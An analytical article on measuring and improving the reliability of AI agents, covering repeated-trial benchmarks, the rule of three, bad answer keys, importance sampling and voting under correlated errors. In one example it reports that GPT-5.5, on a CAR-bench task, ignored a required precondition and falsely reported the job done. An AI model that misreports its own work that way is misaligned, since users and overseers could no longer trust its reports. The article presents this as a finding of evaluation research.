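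Part of this flat trend comes from how the study measures reliability. An agent that fails every time gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. The weakest of the 15 agents succeeds on only 17% of tasks but has the fifth-highest consistency, 0.80, mainly because it fails the same tasks repeatedly. The agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks scores only slightly higher, at 0.85, although a customer would find it much better.

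Rabanser and colleagues chose this because they wanted a measure that doesn't simply repeat the success rate. As a result, flat consistency doesn't mean that repeated success has been flat.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Two of the three parts of robustness were already close to 1 for most models, so they had little room to rise.

Predictability has the opposite problem, because it tends to rise with the success rate even if the agent learns nothing about its own limits. The study measures it as one minus the average squared gap between an agent's confidence (from 0 to 1) and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that always reports full confidence therefore scores the same as its success rate. The agent with the 80% success rate scored 0.81, but it would have scored 0.84 by reporting 80% confidence every time.

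The four agents with the highest success rates are also the top four for overall reliability, so success and reliability are clearly related to some extent. The separate measures give better evidence that reliability lags behind success rates. Discrimination hasn't improved on GAIA, and smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. They also found that agents tend to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.

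### When every trial has to succeed

In-car assistants are a good test of consistency, because a driver can't easily check what the assistant has done. CAR-bench gives an agent 58 tools, 19 rules and a simulated driver. Some tasks leave out a tool that the agent needs, and the agent passes only if it reports that it can't do the job. In one such task, the driver wants the windscreen defrosted, and the rules require the fan to be at level 2 first, but the agent has no tool to control the fan. GPT-5.5 turned on the defroster anyway and reported that everything was done.

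Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, ran GPT-5.5 three times on each CAR-bench task. It succeeded on 75.6% of attempts but passed all three on only 59.9% of tasks. It did worst on ambiguous requests, such as "turn on the beams" when the low beams are already on, passing all three attempts on 39.3% of these tasks.

The same team then gave the agent a library of short written instructions that another agent had distilled from successful and failed runs. With the library, GPT-5.5 passed all three attempts on 94.5% of tasks, but the team had built the library using those same tasks, which makes the result much less impressive. On 30 hidden tasks with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the share that passed all three attempts rose from 50% to 70%, and the cost per attempt rose by 59%. That is a real gain from instructions alone, but 70% is still well short of one nine (90%).

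τ-Emotion-Bench, from October 2026, gives the simulated customer a mood, such as frustration or anxiety, and lets the customer walk out. If the agent keeps asking for things it could have looked up, the customer may end the conversation, and the run counts as a failure. Singh, Saeidi and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Emotion-Bench*, used 580 tasks in ten domains, with three runs each. The best agent, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, averaged 78.6% and passed all three runs on 66.5% of tasks.

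Those figures come from runs in which GLM-5.2, an earlier model in the same family, played the customer. When an older Qwen model played the customer on the same tasks, GLM-5.3 passed all three runs on only 31.7% of them. The best agent in that setting, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, averaged 55.9% and passed all three runs on 32.2% of tasks. Changing the simulated customer can halve an agent's score, so all of these scores depend on the customer model as well as the agent.

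Li and colleagues ran the most thorough repeated test so far of a model from autumn 2026. GPT-6 Astra passed all 20 attempts on fewer than half of the business tasks. Developers tend to publish a single average. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Failures that repeat and failures that don't

Repeated runs also show how many of an agent's failures are due to chance. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, runs each task six times. It reports each model's time horizon, the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed at a given rate. GPT-5's 50% time horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always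 succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If GPT-5 succeeds on about half of its attempts at such tasks, roughly two-thirds of its failures come from tasks it never solves. In the data from Li and colleagues, about 70% of GPT-6 Astra's failures were on tasks it failed in all 20 attempts. About half of GPT-5.5's failures on CAR-bench were on tasks it failed in all three attempts, but three attempts are too few to show that an agent can't solve a task.

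This limits what consistency alone can achieve. Suppose a developer could get an agent to succeed every time on any task it had solved at least once. GPT-5.5 would go from 75.6% to 87.7% on CAR-bench, or from 0.6 to 0.9 nines. GPT-6 Astra would go from 58.3% to 71.0%, or from 0.4 to 0.5 nines. Perfect consistency would be valuable, but it would add less than a third of a nine on these tests. Most of the remaining gap to three nines comes from tasks that the agents can't yet do at all, or from errors in the tests themselves.

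### The results in nines

| Test | Agent | Single attempt | Nines | Every attempt | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, 2024 | GPT-4o | 61% | 0.4 | under 25% (8 attempts) | 0.1 |
| τ²-bench retail | Zeng and colleagues' 32B model | 81.6% | 0.7 | 56.1% (4 attempts) | 0.4 |
| τ²-bench telecoms | LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 | 99.3% | 2.2 | – | – |
| GAIA and τ-bench airline | Best of Princeton's 15 | 80.0% | 0.7 | – | – |
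| Software tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours | GPT-5 | about 50% | 0.3 | about 33% (6 attempts) | 0.2 |
| CAR-bench, public tasks | GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 0.6 | 59.9% (3 attempts) | 0.4 |
| CAR-bench, hidden tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.0% | 0.4 | 50.0% (3 attempts) | 0.3 |
| CAR-bench, hidden tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol with added instructions | 76.7% | 0.6 | 70.0% (3 attempts) | 0.5 |
| τ-Emotion-Bench, GLM-5.2 as customer | GLM-5.3 | 78.6% | 0.7 | 66.5% (3 attempts) | 0.5 |
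| τ-Emotion-Bench, Qwen3 as customer | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 55.9% | 0.4 | 32.2% (3 attempts) | 0.2 |
| Simulated business tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 0.4 | 45.6% (20 attempts) | 0.3 |

The single-attempt column is the one to compare with an engineering target, because an agent in use rarely gets the same request 20 times in a row. Only the telecoms result reaches one nine (90%). An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would have to fail 200 times less often to reach three nines (99.9%).

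The telecoms result is the best evidence here that the gap is closing quickly. It suggests that agents can exceed two nines (99%) when the work is narrow and the rules are clear. However, the same model scored 76.5% on airline tasks, so a high score in one domain is weak evidence that an agent will be reliable in another.

Benchmark designers also tend to pick tasks that current models find hard, because a test that every model passes can't be used to compare them. Each figure in the table holds for one test's mix of tasks, so an owner who gives an agent mostly easy requests could see a much higher success rate than any listed. Rabanser and colleagues point out that in reliability engineering, a failure probability is meaningful only once you have defined what counts as a failure, which demands the system will face, and under what conditions. They say that none of these is settled for agents.

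The standard for success matters just as much. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

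The 65% is a grade for the quality of the work, so it shouldn't be read as a success rate of 0.5 nines. None of the six models met the standard on any task, so their success rates are all zero. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, the analysis of a data centre, so a lower standard would give them a success rate above zero. An agent whose work earns 82% could save its reviewer a lot of time, but someone at Epoch would still have to read the work before sending it out.

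### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

Some people doubt that reliability needs separate study. An agent that succeeds on every task is consistent by definition, and it can correctly report full confidence every time, so they think developers should just keep making models more capable.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only as accuracy approaches 100%, and that current agents are far from that. They expect the gap to last, because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. In the meantime, they argue, owners still need to know whether an agent with a given success rate is predictable or erratic.

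I think each side is right for a different range of success rates. At an 80% success rate, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1 and pass^8 anywhere from 17 to 80%, so both are worth measuring separately. At 99.9%, failures are so rare that consistency can't be lower than 0.996 and pass^8 must be between 99.2 and 99.9%. Consistency is therefore useful to measure in today's agents, but you would learn very little from it about an agent that met the engineering targets.

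A 99.9% success rate on one set of instructions doesn't guarantee any level of success when customers make the same requests in their own words, and the one run in a thousand that fails could still do serious harm, such as deleting a database.

*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) offers some further support for treating the two separately. The paper compares the behaviour of six older agents over about 9,000 attempts at software tasks. GPT-4o and a large Llama model succeeded at almost the same rate, 25% and 26%, but on a measure of how similarly an agent works from task to task, GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama scored 0.07. This evidence is weak because GPT-4o contributed only 116 of the attempts, Llama ran in a different harness, and the large gap vanished when the researchers compared the raw behaviour instead of a model's estimate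 of what drove success. The contrast between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 in the data from Li and colleagues is stronger evidence, since both models worked on the same tasks.

### Simulated customers, one harness and harmless failures

In all of the customer-service tests, the customer is another AI model. Yao and colleagues found that their simulated customer sometimes approved a product without checking whether it had the features it was told to ask for. They reasonably argue that real customers do this too, but nobody has shown that simulated customers make the same mistakes as real ones at the same rate.

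Agents can also learn the patterns of a particular simulator. Zeng and colleagues trained one agent with a very predictable simulated customer, and its training scores rose quickly. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead, the agent's retail score peaked partway through training and then fell sharply. An agent trained with a more varied customer maintained its score better. A high score may therefore partly reflect how well an agent has adapted to one simulator, and the agent could score lower with a company's real customers.

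The choice of harness also affects results. Rabanser and colleagues used only one for each set of tasks, and while checking for leaks they discovered that their GAIA harness had failed on every task with an Excel file because a software component was missing. An agent in that harness would have failed those tasks every time, whatever model it used. They fixed this for the final version. On CAR-bench, the added instructions raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 54 successful attempts out of 90 to 69 without any change to the model. Depending on its harness, a company could do better than the published scores or could easily do worse.

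The numbers also mix trivial failures with serious ones. GAIA requires a near-exact match to the correct answer, so a badly formatted answer can count the same as an invented one. On τ-bench, leaving a sum of money out of a reply counts the same as refunding the wrong order. Princeton's severity grades begin to separate the two, but an AI judge assigns them, and each agent had only 130 ordinary runs on the airline tasks. An agent that did something disastrous once in every thousand tasks would have an 88% chance of not doing it in 130 runs.

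## Statistical limits on proving a high success rate

A short calculation shows how many tasks an agent must complete without a failure before its owner can rule out a given failure rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails on a share p of its tasks, and a tester gives it n different tasks picked at random from the work it will do. The chance that it completes all of them is (1 − p)^n. If that chance is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so a tester who sees one can reject that value of p with 95% confidence. The highest failure rate the tester can't reject is the one for which

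(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, the number of failure-free trials needed to demonstrate a target failure rate is about three divided by that rate.

| Target | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 90% success | 30 tasks |
| 99% success | 300 tasks |
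| 99.9% success | 3,000 tasks |
| 99.999% success | 300,000 tasks |
| SIL 1, continuous: one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| Aviation: one catastrophic failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) |

In the last two rows, only dangerous or catastrophic failures count. An agent that handles ten requests an hour could demonstrate SIL 1 despite many harmless mistakes, but it would need to go 3 million requests without a dangerous failure.

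A test that allows no failures is also hard to pass for an agent that only just meets the target. An agent that succeeds on exactly 99.9% of tasks has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 of them without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it could fail only about once in 28,500 tasks, which is nearly four and a half nines. The tester can instead plan a longer test that allows a failure. About 4,700 tasks with at most one failure would also demonstrate three nines.

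Current agent tests have far too few tasks to prove a high success rate. A perfect score would put the failure rate below about 1.8% on GAIA's 165 questions, just short of two nines (99% success), and below about 11% on the 26 airline tasks in the Princeton study, just short of one nine (90%).

### Running the same task again

The Princeton team ran each of 26 airline tasks five times, but dividing three by the total of 130 trials could understate the agent's failure rate, because repeating a task doesn't test other kinds of request. If 5% of customers' requests are of a kind that the agent always gets wrong, there is a 26% chance that none of the 26 tasks is of that kind. A tester could then run each task a thousand times, get 26,000 clean runs and conclude that the agent fails at most about once in 9,000 tasks, when it really fails once in 20.

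Repeated runs add some information when outcomes vary. For estimating a success rate, k runs on each of n tasks are worth about

nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent tasks, where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs on the same task. For the agent with the highest success rate in the Princeton study, two runs disagreed about 9% of the time, compared with 32% if they had been unrelated, so ρ is about 1 − 9/32, or 0.72. If that holds for the airline tasks, the 130 runs are worth about 34 independent tasks. Even a million runs on those 26 tasks would never be worth more than 36.

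The tasks also have to resemble the agent's real work. Reliability engineers call the mix of demands that users place on a system its operational profile. If a bank's agent handles 3,000 address changes without error, the bank can't use that as evidence that the agent will handle disputed payments reliably.

### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

Software engineers ran into these limits decades before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight system that is allowed to fail on one ten-hour flight in a billion. Testing one copy would take over a million years, on average, to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

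When testers fix bugs as they appear, the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later one takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from this improvement using data from six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, removing 23 bugs would make the program reliable enough, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

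Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either. If three versions of a program each fail once in a million executions, and their failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But the tester has to show that the failures are independent, which requires observing joint failures, and these are as rare as the system failures the tester wanted to measure. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably turn up no joint failures, and a tester who then assumed independence would claim a failure rate about 300 times too low.

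Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. They asked what someone with no prior opinion about a program should believe after watching it run for t hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s)

so there is an even chance that it survives as long again. By the same reasoning, an agent that has just completed 1,000 tasks without a failure has about a 50% chance of failing at least once in the next 1,000. A tester with a strong prior belief can be more confident, but then most of the confidence comes from the belief. To conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that a program will probably run for a million, the tester has to believe more or less that at the start.

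Software can still be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention that Bell's telephone switches in the US reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. They argue that nobody can know that a complex system is this reliable until people have used it for a very long time. The same difficulty limits what test mileage can prove about driverless cars.

No test could show that aircraft software meets aviation reliability targets, so the fact that AI agents haven't been shown to meet them is a weaker objection. Agents can still be held to a 99.9% success rate, which a tester could check with a few thousand tasks.

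### What else can count as evidence

Littlewood and Strigini found that the other grounds an engineer might have for trusting a system were each useful but limited. For example, if all n of a developer's earlier products made by the same method met their targets, and we knew nothing else, the chance that the next one does is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which is far too low for a critical system. Mathematical proofs can rule out some kinds of error, but they apply to a formal description of the system, which may not match the system or the world it works in.

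Another approach is to change a trusted design a little at a time and let each version build up a record before changing it again. This approach suits agents badly because switching to a new model may change the whole agent's behavior. Earlier trials without failures are then, at best, indirect evidence of the new agent's reliability.

The most practical suggestion is to cap the reliability that anyone may claim for the software and get the rest from separate safeguards, as the IEC draft does for ordinary control systems. Under guidelines for the UK nuclear industry, nobody could assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence. For an agent, the cap could be the lowest failure rate that its owner has the resources to test.

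In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini denied that they had earlier set a fixed limit of this kind for all software. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its owner can collect. If the evidence falls short, they would rather society openly accept a less strict target than pretend that the system meets a stricter one.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) adapted this kind of reasoning to language models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They define reliability as the chance that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failing, for a stated mix of tasks. Because people disagree about which prior beliefs to start from, the method uses a range of them and reports the range of results.

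A simplified example shows how much the estimate can depend on earlier evidence. Suppose an agent has passed 165 tasks out of 165. If its owner initially considered every success rate equally likely, the chance that it will pass all of the next 1,000 tasks is 14%. If the owner also has earlier evidence equivalent to 3,000 more passes with no failures, the chance is 76%. An owner who reported only the second figure would be relying mostly on the earlier evidence, which would need to be reliable.

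The full method also shares results between related tasks, so a model's record in Python affects the estimate for C++. However, it assumes that the model starts each task afresh. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that this assumption fails for agents whose tasks affect one another through memory or tools, and that assessing these agents requires a different statistical model.

### Wrong answer keys

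Many agents have an advantage over flight software because they fit an exception Butler and Finelli made for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If a task takes five minutes, 1,000 copies of an agent can finish 300,000 tasks in about 25 hours. Finding the computing time to demonstrate five nines is therefore easier than writing 300,000 different, realistic tasks and knowing the correct outcome of each.

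Littlewood and Strigini noticed in 2011 that faster computers had made it feasible to simulate very long tests. The main doubt had become whether the software that ran and graded the tests was correct.

If a share e of a test's answer keys is wrong, a perfect agent that fails all of those tasks will score 1 − e. The test then can't measure more than −log₁₀(e) nines, however many tasks it contains, so a test for three nines can have at most one wrong key in a thousand.

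τ-bench had far more than that. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reviewed every task and found that errors limited scores to roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks, or 0.5 and 1.1 nines. One retail key required the agent to exchange an item for the identical item, which the shop's rules forbid. One airline key sent a $150 voucher to a passenger with a delayed flight. The rules allow that only if the passenger changes or cancels the booking, and this passenger didn't want to do either.

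Many instructions were also too vague. In some tasks, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the answer key accepts only one. When Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks, GPT-5's success rate rose from 45% to 79% on airline tasks and from 77% to 81% on retail tasks, with no change to the agent. They say the errors were still present in τ²-bench, so bad answer keys may explain part of the difference between LongCat's telecoms and airline scores.

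When Rabanser and colleagues left out the 24 airline tasks with such errors, success rates rose for all agents. Calibration also improved, because agents that were confident and right were no longer marked as overconfident, but consistency didn't reliably improve. Dropping flawed tasks raises the highest success rate an agent can reach, but it also leaves fewer tasks, which loosens the bound from the rule of three. Repairing tasks is better than dropping them, and the 2026 version of τ-bench has more than 75 fixes, according to Future AGI's *tau bench explained*.

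Expert review doesn't guarantee correct answer keys either. BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries, used double-blind annotation and then expert review, but *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports widespread errors in part of it. An AI reviewer found more of these errors than the human experts had.

A wrong answer key can also hide a failure. If the key calls for a forbidden voucher, an agent that sends it to the passenger passes. Errors in the keys can therefore raise scores as well as lower them, so a tester can't correct for them by adding a few points.

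### What remains after the keys are fixed

When models score about 95% on a test, developers often assume that the remaining errors are the test's fault and move on to a harder one. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*. They gave several models questions from 15 older tests and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the answer keys, removed bad questions, and called the revised tests "platinum" benchmarks. This method misses a wrong answer in the key if every model agrees with it, so the original tests may contain more errors than they found.

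The assumption was about half right. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, models averaged 18.8 errors on the original 300 questions and 4.3 after the cleaning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the average fell only from 10.1 to 5.2, and every model still got at least one question wrong.

Some of the remaining failures followed a pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked how many six-seat buses a school needs for 4,422 students. It correctly calculated 737, then rounded up to 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus. It made this mistake 20% of the time on similar problems where the answer was a prime number. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes. But a test of a few hundred random questions could easily miss a fault this specific.

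### Looking for failures where they cluster

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses such patterns to measure very low failure rates. The researchers took nine arithmetic problems modelled on GSM8K and replaced the names and numbers with blanks that can be filled in to make about 100,000 variants of each. A computer can calculate the right answer to every variant, so nobody has to write the answer keys by hand.

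The test covered three small models. Each model answered every variant between 4 and 24 times, depending on the setting, and its most common answer counted. This vote removes most random slips and leaves the mistakes that a model makes repeatedly. In three cases, a single value in a single blank accounted for more than four-fifths of the failures.

| Model | Value behind most failures | Share of failures | Typical mistake |
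|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | One cup of water in a ratio of sugar to water | 86% | Converting the cup to 16 teaspoons |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | Two-sevenths of the golf balls are blue | 82% | Working out 2/7 of 84 as 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | An area of 35 | 81% | Multiplying 35 by 43 incorrectly |

If most failures involve a few values, a tester can learn more by trying those values more often, as long as the final estimate corrects for it. Kim and colleagues do this in six steps:

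1. Start by giving every value in every blank an equal chance.
2. Generate a batch of questions, run the model on them and keep the failures.
3. Work out how often each value appears among the failures, giving less weight to questions that the sampling has made more common.
4. Move each value's chance a tenth of the way towards its share of the failures. If there were no failures, leave the chances alone.
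5. Repeat this ten times, then mix in some of the original equal chances, so that every question can still come up.
6. Draw the final sample. Count each failure as P/Q of a failure, where P is the question's original chance of coming up and Q is its new chance, and divide the total by the number of questions.

The last step is called importance sampling, and it keeps the estimate correct on average. Suppose 100 of 100,000 variants fail, and 80 of those contain a value that appears in a tenth of all variants. A random sample of 10,000 would include about 10 failures. If the tester makes half the sample contain that value, it will include about 41. About 40 of these contain the value, and each counts as 0.2 of a failure (0.1/0.5). The other one counts as 1.8 (0.9/0.5). The weighted total is still about 10 in 10,000, but the estimate is as precise as one from a random sample of about 19,000.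 Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the one failure without the value, so the method works best when nearly all failures contain it.

The reduction in runs varied accordingly in Kim and colleagues' experiments. For Gemini on the problem with the area of 35, random sampling needed 156 times as many runs as the method to reach the same precision. Most reductions were more than twofold, but no other pairing of a model and a problem exceeded 17-fold. On another problem, Gemini failed 2.6% of the time and its failures were more spread out, so the method needed almost as many runs as random sampling.

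The estimates showed differences between models that would score the same on an ordinary test. On one problem, gpt-oss failed on 0.025% of questions, Gemini on 0.033% and Qwen on 0.061%. All three succeeded more than 99.9% of the time, but Qwen failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss. On a test of 300 such questions, each would have had at least an 83% chance of a perfect score. When a model had no failures in a million runs, Kim and colleagues could put its failure rate below 5.3 in a million, a success rate above 99.999% (five nines) on one type of arithmetic problem.

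These runs took less computation than it might seem, because the team stored 16 to 40 answers to each variant and drew the votes from those. They also counted each vote as one run, however many answers it used. The savings are a fair comparison between the two ways of sampling, but someone starting from scratch would have to generate up to 24 answers per run.

When failures are clustered, developers can eliminate many of them with one fix. If they corrected how gpt-oss handles two-sevenths, they would remove 82% of its failures on that problem and gain about 0.7 of a nine. They would then need to test the model again, since a fix can introduce new mistakes.

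### Why this doesn't yet work for agents

Kim and colleagues could calculate P/Q because they knew every possible question and its probability. A customer can phrase a request in any number of ways, and nobody knows how likely each one is. An agent's result also depends on what happens during the task, such as how the customer answers a question or what a tool returns.

The method adjusts each blank separately, so it could perform poorly on a failure that requires a particular combination, such as a non-refundable ticket and two credit cards. It also relies on voting to filter out random errors, and Kim and colleagues expect it to be less effective without voting. An agent can't use voting for an action such as a refund, because it would have to issue the refund 16 times before comparing the results.

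Most agents don't need this method yet. If an agent fails one task in five, a few hundred random tasks are enough to show that its success rate is far below 99.9%. The method will matter more for narrow agents that already succeed more than 99% of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend generating new test tasks by varying their details instead of reusing a fixed list. An airline could vary the fare, the number of bags and the payment method, calculate the correct result from its own rules, and run more tests on the kinds of tasks the agent fails. It might then be able to demonstrate a low failure rate on the generated tasks, but it would still need evidence that its customers' requests are similar to them.

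## Experiments that combine many attempts or add checks

An agent that fails one task in ten could still be part of a system that fails one in a thousand. Engineers have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts. Bits often flip in computer memory and on data links, and error correction repairs nearly all of them. Fail-safe aircraft design likewise assumes that any part may break. If the same approach works for agents, a low success rate on single attempts need not limit the system's reliability.

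### What a vote can do

The simplest method is to give several agents the same question and take the majority answer. If each agent is wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent, three agents get it wrong when at least two of them are wrong:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p at 10%, this is 2.7% + 0.1%, or 2.8%. With five agents, the majority is wrong only if at least three agents are, which happens 0.9% of the time. With nine, the majority is right slightly more than 99.9% of the time, or three nines. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the wrong agents all give the same wrong answer. If their answers differ, the right one can win with less than half the votes.

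It is far too optimistic in another respect. A common-cause failure is a fault that makes several supposedly separate attempts fail together. Suppose a badly worded rule misleads every agent on 2% of inputs, and the agents err independently 10% of the time on the rest. The failure rate per input is then

0.02 + 0.98 × (failure rate of the vote with independent errors)

| Voters | Independent errors only | With a common-cause failure on 2% of inputs |
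|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 2.1% |
| 21 | 0.0001% | 2.0% |

No number of voters brings the failure rate below 2%, or 1.7 nines of reliability. Going from five voters to 21 takes about four times as much compute and prevents less than one failure per 100 inputs.

There is a floor even if no input defeats every agent. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models questions that are harder or easier for all models at once, with a correlation ρ between the models' underlying scores. With unlimited voters, the failure rate falls to

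Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 10% and ρ = 0.5, that is about 3.5%.

For whole tasks, the lowest failure rate achievable by voting can be much higher. GPT-6 Astra failed all 20 attempts at 29% of Li and colleagues' business tasks, so voting among those attempts could not have reduced its failure rate below 29%.

### A million moves without a mistake

An agent that can't finish a job may still be able to do each small part of it, so splitting the job up could lower the floor on its failure rate. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into the smallest possible steps. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. Models that have to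 solve the whole puzzle in one go tend to fail beyond five or six disks.

Meyerson and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini, a small model, make one move per call. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then used the new position in the prompt for the next move. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

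If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it gets k votes ahead first is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

On short answers, the model's error rate was on the order of one move in 1,000. At exactly that rate, a system without voting would make about 1,000 mistakes in the puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes would reduce that to about one mistake on average, and a lead of three would give a 99.9% chance of none. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. Even a model that got one move in ten wrong would have about a 98% chance of a perfect run with a lead of eight.

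The system made every move correctly. By the rule of three, its failure rate was probably below three per million moves, so voting raised reliability per move from about three nines to at least five and a half. But this was a single run of one puzzle, which is weak evidence of how often the system would finish such a puzzle.

The errors weren't fully independent either. When the team allowed long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than independent errors would produce. Discarding those answers reduced this overlap, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting. If the model had been even slightly more likely to choose the wrong move there than the right one, more votes would have made the mistake more likely.

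Meyerson and colleagues chose the Towers of Hanoi, which a few lines of ordinary code can solve, to test whether models can carry out a plan, so they supplied both the plan and the division into steps. An agent that handles a complaint has to work out the steps itself, and a mistake there can make all the later votes irrelevant. The puzzle also suits voting because each answer is short and has one correct form. Two agents that each write 100 moves, or a page of prose, will rarely produce the same thing. The team has begun to let agents vote on how to split a problem, with promising early results on multiplying long numbers.

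### The claim of 3.4 failures per million

In *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Patel, Surendira and colleagues at Lyzr, a company that sells agent software, apply the same idea to invoices, support tickets and contracts. Their system breaks a task into small actions, gives each action to five agents running on models from different developers, and adds agents, up to 13, if their vote is close. They say that, with models that each get 5% of actions wrong, the system makes 3.4 errors per million actions, which is the target of Six Sigma, a quality programme that began at Motorola.

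The figure of 3.4 failures per million appears to be calculated rather than measured. According to an appendix, the failure rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", which is the voting arithmetic for independent errors. The paper doesn't report how many actions the team tested, and demonstrating that rate would take about 880,000 actions without a failure. For 13 agents with 5% error rates, the formula gives about 1.0 failures per million, not 3.4.

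Patel and colleagues report some results that look like measurements, and these count against the claim. About 11% of votes were close enough to need more agents. If each agent erred independently 5% of the time, two or more of the first five would be wrong on only 2.3% of actions. Either the agents were wrong more than 5% of the time, or they tended to be wrong together, or many of the actions had no clear right answer.

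They also report an error correlation of about 0.08 between models from different developers. The paper has a formula for the highest failure rate that a given correlation allows:

(1 − ρ) × (failure rate if independent) + ρ × p

With ρ at 0.08 and p at 5%, this comes to about 0.4%, or 4,000 failures per million, which is roughly 1,200 times the claimed rate. With 13 agents, the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.00005. The paper gives this limit as 0.99 because of an algebra error.

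Adding agents only when the vote is close also misses some errors, because no agents are added when four of the first five give the same wrong answer. If each agent errs independently 5% of the time, four or more of the first five would be wrong about 30 times per million actions. It is safer to treat 3.4 per million as the failure rate of voting under ideal conditions, and the real rate as unknown.

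### Programmers who made the same mistakes

Software engineers have tested the assumption of independence in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system votes on the outputs. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 test cases, and then all of them ran on the same million random cases.

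Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two cases where eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with the computer's limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a line in two different orders. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved programs from both universities, so the overlap wasn't due to one university's teaching.

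Their published counts also show how much voting would have helped. An average program failed on 702 cases per million. If you pick three of the 27 programs at random, at least two of them fail together on about 37 cases per million, compared with about one if failures were independent. A majority vote among three would therefore have cut the failure rate by a factor of about 19, a gain of 1.3 nines instead of the 2.8 expected under independence. Knight and Leveson accept that their result comes from one small problem, and they conclude only that the method may improve reliability less than the independence calculation predicts.

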